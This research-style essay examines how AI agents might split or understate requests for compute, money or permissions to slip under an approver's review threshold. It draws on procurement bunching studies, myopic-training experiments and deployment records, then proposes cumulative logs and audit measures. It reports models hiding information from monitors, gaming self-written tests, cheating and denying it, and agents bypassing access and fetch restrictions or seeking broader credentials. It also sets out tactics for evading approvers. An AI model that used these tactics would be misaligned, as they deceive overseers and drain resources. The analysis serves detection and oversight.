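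With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to convey nationality through tone. In one example, it described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably but raised doubts about an English applicant with identical finances. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality found almost nothing to penalise. With MONA, changing an applicant's nationality made no difference to the model's decisions.

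The researchers then changed how they computed the estimate $r^A$. They had a fixed copy of the model read the rewritten application and decide on the loan, and they scored the writer by the result instead of asking an overseer to judge the application. The writer again conveyed nationality through tone, although its training was still myopic.

This result is probably the closest of these to an agent that writes funding requests for an AI approver. The writer learned to slant its description of the facts so that a fixed reader would make the decision that earned a reward. But the experiment rewarded correct decisions rather than approvals, and each decision involved only one document, so the writer could not ask in stages.

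Like any myopic training, MONA still encourages an agent to split a large request into smaller ones if each approval earns its own reward. It also gives the agent an incentive to make a useless request look like a valuable pilot.

The method can also make an agent less capable, because the agent learns only plans whose value the overseer can see in advance. Farquhar and colleagues cite a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that at first looked like a mistake to top players. Similarly, an agent might request an unusual 20-unit experiment that would save 80 units later, but get no credit for it if the overseer didn't understand why it would work.

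In a third experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself, and part of its reward depended on passing its own tests. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write easy tests, so it earned high rewards for poor programs. The model trained with MONA earned lower rewards but wrote better programs. Farquhar and colleagues still advised developers in January 2025 to rely on better monitoring for the systems of that time and keep MONA for much more capable ones.

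### Models that work out what earns a reward

A model might also learn to split its requests without ever asking for resources during training. It could learn from many other tasks a general habit of working out what its grader rewards, which researchers call reward-seeking, and then apply that habit to an approver.

Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking. A model that decides not to cheat on a coding test because a grader would probably notice is reward-seeking, but it isn't reward hacking. An agent that discloses its full need only because it expects an audit would be similar. Its requests would look honest until it concluded that nobody was checking.

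Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, measured reward-seeking by changing what models believed about their graders. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other implied the reverse. The researchers then put both copies in a situation where finishing a coding task meant breaking an explicit promise.

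They applied this to versions of o3, an OpenAI model, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In an early version, the copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing broke its promise 40% of the time, compared with 24% for the other copy. In a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, widening the gap from 16 to 78 percentage points.

The late version's 87% was close to its rate before it saw any of the documents, so it may already have been acting as if finishing the task was what counted. Across 14 coding tests, beliefs about graders also tended to become more influential during training, while the influence of beliefs about other authorities changed comparatively little.

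In a separate test, Højmark and colleagues compared gpt-oss-120b with a version trained in reward hacking. Changing a model's beliefs about the grader shifted its behaviour by an average of 33 points in the original and 86 in the reward-hacking version. Learning to cheat on one kind of task may make a model more responsive to what it believes a grader will reward on other tasks.

This weakens the protection that comes from an agent never having split up its requests in training. If the agent had learned to look for what earns approval, and it read that its approver closely examines anything above 25 units, it could work out that it should split a large request into requests of 25 units or less.

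The o3 results come from unreleased versions without safety training. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was a course project, but it is a reason to doubt that every run of reinforcement learning produces reward-seeking.

The variety of the training tasks might explain some of the difference. In the toy model from *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking becomes more likely as the tasks become more diverse, because reasoning about the reward can help on all of them while a particular trick works only on some. On this account, an agent trained only on compute requests would be more likely to pick up a narrow habit, such as asking for 25 units, and an agent trained on thousands of different tasks would be more likely to consider what the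 approver rewards.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Researchers could use a method like this to check whether agents split requests more often because of the reward for approvals or because of something else in the training.

Released models differ widely in how often they cheat. The security startup Gray Swan publishes its safety test results in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers 20 models on ordinary tasks with shortcuts available. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. In one scenario, an agent assigned to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

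These tests don't include requests for resources, and they measure finished models, so they can't show what training on approvals would add. But the results vary so widely that an organisation may learn little about one developer's model from a result for another's. Asking an agent whether it has split a request may not help either. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models in a July test by the UK's AI Security Institute cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and most would not admit it when asked.

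Højmark and colleagues' method could provide a direct test without any training on approvals. Researchers would give different documents to two copies of an agent. One copy's documents would imply that its grader counts approvals, and the other's would imply that its grader checks whether the first request disclosed the full need. If the first copy split its requests much more often, the agent would already be adjusting its requests to what the documents implied would be rewarded.

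### How quickly a rare tactic could spread

In the earlier calculation with the threshold approver, a single update raised the rate of splitting from 10% to about 36%. Real training would probably start more slowly if splitting were rare. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an attempt to predict how common a behaviour will become during reinforcement learning. Its method combines how often the behaviour occurs beforehand with how much better it scores than the alternatives. For each batch of training data, the gain in the behaviour's log-weight, which determines how likely the model is to produce it, is

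$$\Delta\theta=\kappa\eta\cdot\pi\cdot\bar{A}$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of attempts that show the behaviour, and $\bar{A}$ is how many standard deviations their average reward lies above the average for all attempts at the same task. The constant $\kappa\eta$ depends on the training set-up.

With the same approver and reward as in the earlier calculation, $\bar{A}$ is about 1.6 and $\pi\bar{A}$ is 0.16 if the agent splits in 10% of attempts. If it splits in only 1% of attempts, $\bar{A}$ rises to about 1.95 but $\pi\bar{A}$ falls to about 0.02, so the initial push towards splitting is only about an eighth as strong.

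An agent's existing habits can also determine which of several rewarded tactics it learns. In one version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so the model received more reward for mentioning nationality openly. It still conveyed nationality through tone. The researchers suspect this was because the model already tended not to mention nationality before training. An agent that starts by making modest requests might similarly keep making them even if asking openly for the full amount would bring more reward.

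Training could make appeals to past spending more common even if they don't persuade anyone. Soubki and colleagues trained a simple simulated learner with a reward that depended only on the hidden quality of its actions. They also gave the actions a trait that was correlated with quality but didn't affect the reward. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative.

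Suppose an agent makes good progress in half of its attempts at a job before it asks for more compute. The approver considers only progress, and grants 80% of the requests that follow good progress and 40% of the others. The agent mentions past spending in 60% of the requests that follow good progress and 20% of the others. Past spending is then mentioned in 40% of all requests but in about 47% of the approved ones. Training that reinforced approved requests would make these mentions more common, even though the approver ignored them.

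Researchers could test whether an appeal affects approval by deleting it from some requests and leaving everything else the same. If the approver granted just as many requests without it, the agent would have picked up the habit of appealing as a by-product of doing good work. The habit could still do harm if the agent moved to an approver who was easier to sway.

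## Records of request splitting in human organisations

In *Managing the Resource Allocation Process* (1970), a study of how large companies decide on investments, Joseph Bower describes a division that built a plant without asking head office for the money. Its managers paid for the work through expense orders, each small enough for the division to approve on its own. Head office noticed only when the managers needed a chimney, which cost more than the division's approval limit and couldn't be split into smaller orders.

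The limit applied to each order, and nobody at head office added the orders up. Even a running total of the division's investment requests would not have included the plant, because the managers had recorded it as expenses. An AI agent could similarly split one need into requests for compute, paid software and other agents' time, if a different approver handles each.

The chimney exposed the plan because it could not be split into smaller requests. Compute can be divided almost without limit, so an agent that splits its requests for compute may never have to make a large one. Access to a system is often more like the chimney, because part of an administrator's password gives no access.

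Managers have a reason to split requests, because companies judge them partly on whether their businesses grow, and a business can't grow much without money for a plant. But Bower's case is a single anecdote, and people tell it because head office found out. To learn how common request splitting is, researchers need records of many requests, including those that nobody questioned.

### Measuring an excess below a limit

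Government purchasing records can be used to look for request splitting. The law often sets an exact contract value above which stricter rules apply, and many governments publish the value of each contract. Economists can look for bunching just below the threshold by estimating how many contracts of each size there would be without it and comparing that with the actual number.

Palguta and Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, studied a Czech reform of July 2006. Until then, public bodies generally had to let any firm compete. The reform allowed officials to instead invite at least five firms of their choice if they expected a contract to cost less than a threshold, which was 20 million Czech crowns (about $1 million) for construction.

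Palguta (2016), in *Economic Impact of Voting and Procurement Rules*, a dissertation that includes the same study, explains the method in detail. The researchers first counted the construction contracts in bands 250,000 crowns wide. They then fitted a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the three bands just below the threshold, where they expected the excess. The curve gives a predicted count $\hat{C}_j$ for each band $j$, which they compared with the real count $C_j$:

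$$B=\sum_{j}\left(C_j-\hat{C}_j\right),\qquad b=\frac{B}{\text{average }\hat{C}_j}$$

Both the sum and the average cover only the bands just below the threshold. $B$ is the number of extra contracts, and $b$ is $B$ divided by the number expected in one band. To account for where the extra contracts came from, the researchers also raised the curve above the threshold until the predicted and real totals matched.

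They found 581 extra construction contracts in the three bands, where the curve predicts about 186, so the real number was about four times the expected one. They put the excess at 935%, which compares the extra contracts in all three bands with the predicted count in one band, about 62. The excess was 303% for services and 200% for goods. Palguta suggests that the value of construction work or consulting is harder for outsiders to check than the price of computer hardware.

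The researchers estimated that officials had manipulated 1,364 contracts, or 11% of all those awarded under the new procedure. This percentage is a better measure of how common the behaviour was than the size of the spike, since a large spike in a narrow range can still be a small share of all contracts.

The Hungarian investigative outlet Atlatszo reported in *Below the radar* that suppliers had received almost 6 billion forints (about €20 million) since 2011 from contracts marginally below the limit for open tenders. Some of those contracts would have been that size anyway, so a count of contracts below a limit is weak evidence of splitting without an estimate of how many to expect.

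A spike at 20 million could also appear because people like round numbers, even if no rule changed at that value. Palguta and Pertold therefore also compared the contracts with those from before the reform, when officials liked round numbers just as much but had no threshold to avoid. This lowered the estimates of manipulation. *Discretion and political favoritism* (Celis Galvez, Titl and Schotanus, 2025) studied later Czech threshold changes, in 2012 and 2016, and again found a concentration of contracts.

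### Splitting, understating and making do with less

An excess of contracts below a threshold can arise in at least three ways. With a threshold of 20 million crowns, an official who expects to spend 24 million could award two contracts for 12 million, record an estimate of 19.9 million, or buy a smaller building. The first two get around the rule, while the third saves money. This test can miss a requester who splits a need into equal parts well below the limit, because two contracts for 12 million would not appear in the bands just below 20 million.

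Czech officials could easily understate a contract's value. The threshold applied to the anticipated value, which engineers at each public body estimated from lists of standard costs. These standards varied between bodies, and nobody strictly enforced them. Firms could also bid more than the estimate. The Czech excess may therefore come largely from low estimates, and any AI agent that writes its own forecast could use the same tactic.

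In the United States, the third explanation seems to matter most. *Rules versus discretion in public procurement* (Carril, 2021) examined federal contracts from 2006 to 2016. Above a threshold, a purchasing officer has to write a detailed plan for evaluating bids, have a team score them, and negotiate with the best bidders. Below it, the officer can work from informal quotations. The government raised this threshold from $100,000 to $150,000 at the start of the 2011 financial year, and the spike in contracts moved with it. In 2011, there were large spikes at both values.

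Carril tested whether splitting explained the spike. If offices were dividing large contracts, the spike should come mainly from offices that bought from the same firm several times in a year. But it looked almost the same among offices and firms that had dealt with each other only once, and very similar among offices that had bought a given type of product once that year.

Another test used the change in the threshold. An office that had been splitting $120,000 purchases into two contracts could now use one. If splitting caused the bunching, offices with a lot of bunching before 2011 should therefore have awarded fewer contracts afterwards, but they awarded more compared with other offices.

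These tests make splitting an unlikely explanation for most of the spike, but they could have missed some of it. The first two would not detect splitting by an office that bought different parts of one project from different suppliers, as Bower's division may have done. The third measures only the net change in the number of contracts, so new purchases could hide a fall in split ones. The data also leave out purchases of $5,000 or less, where employees with government purchase cards might do much of their splitting.

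Carril estimates that the higher threshold added about 4,100 contracts a year and more than $500 million in spending, around 9% of spending on contracts between $50,000 and $300,000. About a third of the increase in contracts above $100,000 came from purchases that offices had previously kept smaller to avoid the stricter rules. The rest came from purchases the offices would not otherwise have made.

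An AI agent that wants 28 units of compute might similarly ask for 25 to avoid a slow review, and then manage with 25. This would look like the start of a split request, but it would not harm the organisation if the job still got done. An auditor could tell the two apart only by checking whether the agent later asked for more compute for the same job.

### Whether avoiding review does harm

Palguta and Pertold found that manipulated contracts in the Czech Republic were about three times as likely to go to firms that could hide their owners. These firms had issued bearer shares, which belong to whoever holds the paper, so an official could secretly own part of a company that won a contract. Just below the thresholds, these firms also received higher prices, relative to the anticipated value, than firms with traceable owners. The researchers had no data on the quality of the work, so they couldn't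 establish whether the public got worse buildings.

Szucs (2024), in *Discretion and Favoritism in Public Procurement*, studied a Hungarian reform and found that buyers manipulated contract values to avoid auctions. Giving buyers more discretion raised prices, led them to choose less productive contractors, and benefited firms with connections.

Carril found that American contracts between $100,000 and $150,000 did better after the change made them eligible for the simpler procedure. Their cost overruns fell by about $2,800 on average, or 32%, and their delays by 5.7 days, or 7%. They also needed fewer changes after signing, and officials terminated slightly fewer of them. Part of the improvement could reflect a different mix of purchases after 2011, but the results hardly changed when Carril compared contracts from the same office for the same type of product.

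Avoiding strict rules might have benefits in Italy too. *Procurement with Manipulation*, by Coviello, Guglielmo and colleagues, found substantial manipulation of public works contracts just below the thresholds, which increased the use of discretionary procedures. A VoxEU column on the study suggests that getting around the rules might improve quality, while also creating more opportunities for abuse. Bunching below a threshold therefore shows that people are avoiding a rule, but not necessarily that they are wasting money.

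The results may differ partly because the share of officials who want what the government wants varies. Carril's model has two kinds of official, those who seek the best deal for the government and those who overpay because they are corrupt or lazy. Strict rules stop the second kind from overpaying but burden both with paperwork. Carril estimates that the first kind handles more than 82% of contracts and that the rules cost an average of $12,800 per contract.

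A rough calculation shows why this favours light rules. The paperwork for 100 contracts costs $1.28 million. If officials of the second kind handle 18 of them, the rules are worthwhile only if they prevent about $71,000 of waste on each of those 18, which is a lot for contracts worth little more than $100,000. If those officials handled 60, preventing about $21,000 of waste on each would be enough. The full model, which also accounts for how well firms carry out the work, puts the best threshold at $345,000.

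An organisation could make the same calculation for its AI agents, but it would have to estimate the share of bad requests differently. American purchasing officers are more than 35,000 separate people, so dishonesty in a few is little evidence about the rest. A hundred copies of one model share the same training. If that training taught one copy to understate its needs, it probably taught the others to do the same, so the organisation can't count on 82 of them to be honest.

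### Low first estimates

The procurement studies mostly compare contracts within a narrow range of sizes. For bridges, railways and other large public works, researchers have instead compared promoters' first estimates with the final costs. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002), in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, did this for 258 transport projects worth about $90 billion. Almost nine in ten cost more than estimated. The average overrun was 28% across all projects, 45% for rail and 20% for roads.

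Flyvbjerg and colleagues argue that honest mistakes can't explain these underestimates. If forecasters were just bad at predicting costs, they should overestimate about as often as they underestimate, and improve with experience. The researchers found no improvement over 70 years and concluded that promoters deliberately gave low figures to get their projects approved.

Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018), in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, dispute this and attribute much of the gap to error and to changes in what the projects included. Suppose a city approves a tram line and later adds two stations. If researchers compare the final bill with the first estimate, the new stations count as an overrun, even if the estimate was accurate for the original line. If they compare the bill with the price in the construction contract instead, much of the overrun can disappear.

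An overrun is better measured from the contract price when judging how well a builder controlled costs, and from the first estimate when judging whether the approver, who relied on that estimate, knew what the project would cost. An overrun caused by changes in scope can still be strategic, since a promoter who expects to need the two stations can leave them out until the city has committed itself. Readers can't tell from the size of an overrun what the promoter expected.

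*Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* (Eliasson and Fosgerau, 2013) argues that forecasting errors in both directions can still produce mostly overruns, because approvers choose which projects to fund. Suppose every project costs 100 units, and honest forecasters are equally likely to estimate 70, 100 or 130. If the approver funds only projects with estimates of 100 or less, the funded projects have an average estimate of 85 but still cost 100. They run about 18% over in total, even though the estimates for all projects, funded or not, average 100.

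Training on approvals would turn this selection effect into a habit. Suppose an AI agent makes the same honest errors and its developer reinforces only the approved requests. Under the simple update rule used earlier, the estimates of 130 disappear after one update and the agent's average estimate falls from 100 to 85. The agent would then systematically underestimate without ever intending to mislead. If the approver preferred estimates of 70 to estimates of 100, further training would lower the average further.

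If an agent trained in this way had to disclose its expected total, it could give a figure of 85, believe it, and later ask for another 15. A check for lies would not detect this, so the developer would have to compare past estimates with actual use, including for some jobs that the approver would normally refuse.

### Small appropriations that grow

Aaron Wildavsky's *The Politics of the Budgetary Process* (1964), a study of US federal budgeting based largely on interviews, describes a tactic closer to incremental framing. An agency could start a large programme by requesting a sum that seemed insignificant. It could then treat the programme as part of its base, the existing spending that legislators expected to continue and rarely re-examined. It could also make a prior-investment appeal, arguing that stopping would waste the money already spent.

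Head office didn't know about the plant in Bower's case, but legislators could look up what a programme had cost so far. They concentrated on each year's increase because reviewing every programme from the beginning each year would have taken far too long. An approver can therefore have the running total available and still judge only the latest increase.

Wildavsky's account doesn't show how often agencies planned the growth. A small programme may grow because it works, and its agency may not know at the start how large it should become. To tell planned growth from unplanned growth, a researcher would need the agency's own first-year forecast, which an agency that wanted to hide the total had good reason not to write.

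### From officials to AI agents

Two features of these cases also apply to AI agents. The requester is more likely to get approval, or has less work to do, if the request stays below a limit, and the approver doesn't see or doesn't consider the total of the requests. Neither feature depends on human psychology. An agent rewarded for approvals, whose approver judges each request separately, is in much the same position as Bower's managers.

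AI agents would probably also adapt quickly to a new threshold. The American spike had largely moved to the new threshold within about two years, and some of the delay may have come from contracts already worked out under the old rule. Officials could read the new limit in the regulations rather than discover it by trial and error. An agent that can read its approver's policy could adapt immediately, even if it had never split a request in training.

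Human officials also have reasons for restraint that an agent may lack. US federal rules forbid officers from splitting a purchase to qualify for the simpler procedure, suspected splitting has led to audits, and an officer who is caught could lose their career. An agent has no career to protect, and the prospect of an audit affects it only if its training penalised such requests or if it otherwise cares about the consequences. Carril's evidence that splitting is uncommon among federal officers is therefore weak reassurance that agents would not do it.

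Career incentives can also encourage manipulation. In Italy, Coviello and colleagues found manipulation in administrations led by appointed officials but not in those led by elected ones. The thresholds applied to both, so the difference may come from how officials get and keep their jobs, or from what kind of person takes each job. The nearest equivalent for an AI agent is how developers train it and how organisations decide whether to keep using it. Two agents facing the same limit could behave differently if one had been rewarded for approvals and the other for finished work.

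Officials also learn from colleagues which rules people take seriously. Colleagues might consider it sensible to trim a purchase from $104,000 to $100,000 but outrageous to build a plant on expense orders. A language model has no colleagues who would notice building materials arriving for such a plant. It has read about these norms and may follow them, but reinforcement learning can weaken a norm that reduces the reward.

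Finally, even under the simpler rules, an official has to spend time on each extra contract, collecting quotations, choosing a supplier and checking the delivery. That work keeps people from dividing a purchase into very small pieces, but it would hardly restrain an agent, which can write twenty requests almost as easily as one. Splitting could therefore be much more common among agents than among officials, even if both had the same incentive to avoid review.

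## Records of deployed AI agents that ask for money, compute or permission

Deployed AI agents already make huge numbers of small requests, but mostly because the software around them requires it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long asked its user by default to approve each action, such as running a command or changing a file. So a long log of small requests doesn't mean the agent decided to keep them small, and an approver who grants nearly all of them may have stopped reading them. Incremental framing requires the agent to choose small steps because they will get it more resources. The published records contain plenty of frequent requests and habitual approvals, but no clear case of an agent choosing small steps for this reason.

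### An AI manager that usually agreed

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small shop in the company's offices, where a version of Claude called Claudius sold real products to staff. Anthropic later gave Claudius an AI manager called Seymour Cash, which announced that all financial decisions needed its approval. The manager approved about 89% of Claudius's requests and refused more than 100.

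Claudius was asking to treat customers leniently, not to get anything for itself, and much of the pressure came from staff who enjoyed talking it into bad deals. The published figures don't give the size or order of the requests, so they can't show whether Claudius ever divided a large concession into parts. Anthropic also hadn't trained the model specifically to run a shop. It suspects that many of the problems came from training the models to be helpful, which made them act like a friend who wants to be nice. That could explain both why Claudius asked and why its manager agreed, especially as the two ran on the same underlying model.

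After the manager arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But the manager also tripled the number of refunds and doubled that of store credits, which cost the shop the whole sale. A running total of discounts alone would have shown a large improvement. The effect resembles that of Bower's expense orders, although nothing suggests that the shop's manager planned it.

When customers asked the shop for a new product, Claudius at first quoted low prices and over-optimistic delivery times, without any apparent strategy. After Anthropic made it research both before answering, its quotes became higher and more realistic. An agent that carelessly underestimates its needs and comes back for more would leave much the same record as one that understates them on purpose.

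Claudius came closest to asking for money when it bought inventory, because it had no access to a payment system and had to check with a human before each purchase. Anthropic gives no figures for how often humans refused.

### How often people approve

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%. Anthropic attributes this partly to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. The rates alone don't prove this, because most commands are routine and a careful user would approve most of them too.

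Better evidence comes from a test in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Those who got through 50 prompts may also have been the quickest to click. Anthropic published the results to support replacing most of these prompts with an automatic check, which became the default on several of its plans the same month.

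Even so, there is little other evidence on how approvers behave after dozens of requests. In the earlier worked example, each approval was assumed to cut resistance to the next request by a quarter. Going from approving 83% of dangerous commands to approving 95% cuts resistance by about 72% in total, or only about 2.5% per prompt when spread over 50 prompts. An agent that makes five requests would gain almost nothing from an effect this small, but one that makes hundreds could gain a lot.

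An AI approver can give earlier approvals too much weight. Anthropic examined dangerous actions that its automatic check had let through and found that the check had sometimes treated approval of a similar action as consent to the new one.

### Single commands and whole plans

Users reject 39% of Claude's plans for whole jobs, compared with 3% of single permission prompts. This is the closest evidence in these records that approval rates fall as requests get larger. If users decided on each command independently, Claude would be more likely to get a job of up to 16 commands fully approved by asking for each command separately than by presenting a plan.

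The comparison is rough because rejecting a plan may only mean that the user wants a different approach, and many commands carry out a plan the user has already approved. Reviewing a plan also doesn't guarantee independent judgement. In the randomized trial in Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts chose the option their agent favoured 86% of the time.

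Still, an agent rewarded for approvals would have a reason to skip the plan and start issuing commands. It could also split up its commands, since it can often run three operations either separately or as a single command. Anthropic could check its logs for either habit, for example by testing whether Claude issues smaller commands after a refusal. It has published no such analysis, and the approval rates don't show whether Claude has either habit.

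### From repeated approval to standing permission

Experienced users often stop approving actions one by one. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed millions of interactions with its agents. New users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

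Anthropic interprets this trend as trust building gradually, but adds that some users may be changing a default setting they never liked. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start. Experienced users still monitor Claude, interrupting it in about 9% of its work steps, compared with 5% for new users.

Some of these permissions are much broader than they look. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without a prompt. About 5% of users allowed any command. Another 43% allowed programs such as Python, which Anthropic considers essentially the same as allowing any command, because an agent can use Python to do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission prompts switched off.

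An agent with permission like this no longer needs to split its requests. Its log would contain fewer requests as its access grew, so a rising number of requests would be the wrong sign for an auditor to look for. But these figures describe what users chose to grant, so they don't show that Claude asked for small things first in the hope of getting broader permission later.

### What agents ask for, and when they don't ask

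Claude Code also stops on its own to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. According to The Decoder, Claude was offering a choice between approaches in 35% of these stops, requesting missing credentials or access in 12%, and seeking approval before acting in 11%. An agent that asks more often on harder jobs is probably doing what its users want, so the number of requests is poor evidence that it splits large requests into small ones.

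These figures also cover only part of what agents do. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions agents took through Anthropic's public interface, while finance and most other fields accounted for a few percent each. The best records are therefore about permission to run code, and there are far fewer records of agents asking for a budget.

Agents sometimes get around a restriction without asking anyone. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude got around a restriction on data that required an access token or a fee. In other cases, Claude used link-shortening services to avoid limits in its web-fetching tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, notes that the report gives neither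 the number of incidents nor the share of runs affected, and that the company was still reviewing transcripts.

The shortened links partly resemble splitting, because Claude changed the form of a request to fit a limit and still got what it wanted, a link to the same page. But there was no approver to persuade, and in an automated test the agent may have had nobody to ask. Getting around a restriction on paid data is less like splitting, because it leaves the approver out altogether. An organisation that made large requests nearly impossible to approve might see more splitting and more attempts to get around restrictions, since both become more attractive as honest requests become less likely to succeed.

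Anthropic keeps an internal log of incidents with its agents. It attributes the examples it has published to overeagerness, meaning that the model took more initiative than the user intended. In one case, an agent that couldn't log in to a service searched configuration files for other credentials instead of asking for permission. In a separate incident, a user asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and it tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account instead of starting with limited access.

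*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, by hugobowne, summarises the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Developers publish these cards when they release a model, to report on its behaviour. Monitoring found that Claude got around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its completions (single outputs), and that subagent permission escalation was equally rare. It found no long-term strategic deception. This is mildly reassuring, but at that rate a million completions could still include up to 100 cases of each kind. The categories also don't include repeated requests for compute or money, and if an agent split a large request into small ones, each could look harmless by itself.

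### Overspending without asking

葉 (2026) reports in *企業導入 AI Agent 陷成本泥淖 近半數預算失控超支* that, in a survey by the software review site G2, 46% of companies running agents in production had unexpected cost overruns. G2 attributed the overruns mainly to unbudgeted integration work, weak support after launch and a lack of detailed usage monitoring. All of these can occur without an agent misleading anyone.

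An agent can also run up a large bill by getting stuck. Suppose it keeps retrying a failed step, each attempt adds a page to its record, and the model has to reread the whole record every time. Ten attempts mean reading 55 pages and twenty mean reading 210, so doubling the number of attempts nearly quadruples the reading. Model providers usually charge by the amount of text, although discounts for repeated text can reduce the bill. The bill would consist of many small charges with a large total, as it would after a successful series of split requests, but the agent would have gained nothing and never asked an approver for anything.

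VentureBeat, a technology news outlet, surveyed 107 enterprises through its research arm, VB Pulse. Plumb (2026), in *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending*, reports that 21% of them, about 22 companies, relied only on monitoring after the fact and couldn't stop an agent's spending in real time. With so few companies, the true share could easily be 13% or 29%, even if the sample was random. Another quarter said they control spending by sending heavy work to cheaper models. This lowers the bill but doesn't by itself stop a runaway agent, so the share of enterprises that can't stop one may be higher than 21%.

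The survey measures how exposed companies are. If a company reads its logs only after money is spent, an agent that split its requests could spend the whole amount before anyone added them up. This doesn't show that any agent has done so, and a company that discovered an overrun might well assume that the agent was stuck in a loop and not check.

### One log, several explanations

Clear cases are lacking partly because much of the available data couldn't reveal one. Anthropic can't reliably group the requests that customers' agents send through its public API into sessions, so it analyzes each action in isolation and can't reconstruct longer sequences. It can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but its published figures from there cover approvals, interruptions and the length of runs, not how agents divide up their requests for resources.

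Even a complete log might not show why an agent asked for resources in small steps. Suppose an agent asks for 20 units of compute five times. It may have thought each time that 20 would be enough, then found that the job was harder than expected. It may have a habit of asking in stages. Or it may have known that it needed 100 and kept each request under its approver's 25-unit threshold. If the five requests are equally likely under all three explanations, the log is not evidence for any one of them over the others.

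Repeating the job gives only limited evidence of whether an agent underestimates its needs on purpose. A fresh copy doesn't remember the last attempt, so it could honestly discover each time that the job takes more than it thought. An auditor would first have to give it records of what earlier copies used. If it had read that the job takes 100 units and still opened with an estimate of 20, its later requests would be hard to explain as honest discovery.

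Changing the approval limit could help show whether an agent asks for small amounts out of fixed habit or in response to the limit. If the limit rose from 25 units to 40 and the agent's requests rose from just under 25 to just under 40, a fixed habit couldn't easily explain the increase. But the agent might simply have read the new policy, so the increase wouldn't show that past approvals had taught it to look for limits.

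## What cumulative logs and total budgets detect and prevent

An approver can't notice that five requests belong together unless someone records them in one place. A useful log has an entry for every request, including refused ones. Each entry lists the requester, any agent that created the requester, the purpose, the amount, the reasons, the project's running total, and the total the requester first said it expected to need.

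Software can fill in the log's entries for the requester, the amount and the running total without relying on the agent. The purpose, the reasons and the expected total have to come from the agent, so it can slant them. The log has to keep the agent's first estimate after the agent revises it. Otherwise, an agent that raises its estimate from 40 units to 70 and then to 100 would always seem to be within its estimate.

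### Three measures on a short log

Here is an invented log for an approver who closely reviews any request above 25 units.

| Project | Requester | Amount | Running total | First stated total | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Agent 1 | 24 | 24 | 40 | Process the data files |
| A | Agent 1 | 24 | 48 | 40 | Files larger than expected |
| A | Agent 2, created by Agent 1 | 24 | 72 | 40 | Stopping would waste 48 units |
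| A | Agent 1 | 24 | 96 | 40 | 72 units spent, nearly done |
| B | Agent 3 | 20 | 20 | 100 | Pilot |
| B | Agent 3 | 80 | 100 | 100 | The 20-unit pilot met its target |
| C | Agent 4 | 12 | 12 | 12 | Routine test |

An auditor could start by dividing each project's final total by its first stated total. The result is 2.4 for project A and 1 for the others.

The auditor could also measure the excess of requests just below the review limit. Four of the seven requests are between 23 and 25 units. If a tenth of requests fell in that range before the limit existed, the auditor would expect 0.7 of them here, so the excess is 3.3. The auditor could also count the requests that cite past spending, which are three of the seven, or 43%.

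Project A looks bad on all three measures, but its agent could have been honest. If a unit is an hour of machine time, 24 units is one day, and the agent may have rented the machine a day at a time while it worked through files that really were larger than expected. All four requests near the limit come from project A, so the excess may reflect only one agent's habit. One of the three mentions of past spending comes from project B, which used its pilot as an approver would want.

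These measures can't distinguish an agent that strategically splits up its requests from one that honestly discovers it needs more, because they don't show what the agent expected. They can also miss problems such as waste. An agent that needs 50 units, states a total of 100 and wastes the other 50 still gets a perfect ratio of 1.

The results also depend on how the log groups requests. If Agent 2 had filed its request under a new project name, project A's total would fall to 72 units and its ratio to 1.8.

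### How often a flag is right

Suppose an auditor combines the measures into one test and that 5% of projects are misleading. The test flags 80% of the misleading projects and wrongly flags 20% of the rest. The chance that a flagged project is misleading is then

$$\frac{0.05\times 0.8}{0.05\times 0.8+0.95\times 0.2}=\frac{0.04}{0.23}\approx 0.17$$

About one in six of the projects the test flags is therefore misleading. Out of 1,000 projects, it flags 40 misleading ones and 190 honest ones. Refusing every flagged project would be a bad policy because most of them are honest. Using the flags to decide what to read would work fairly well, because the auditor would find 40 of the 50 misleading projects by reading 230.

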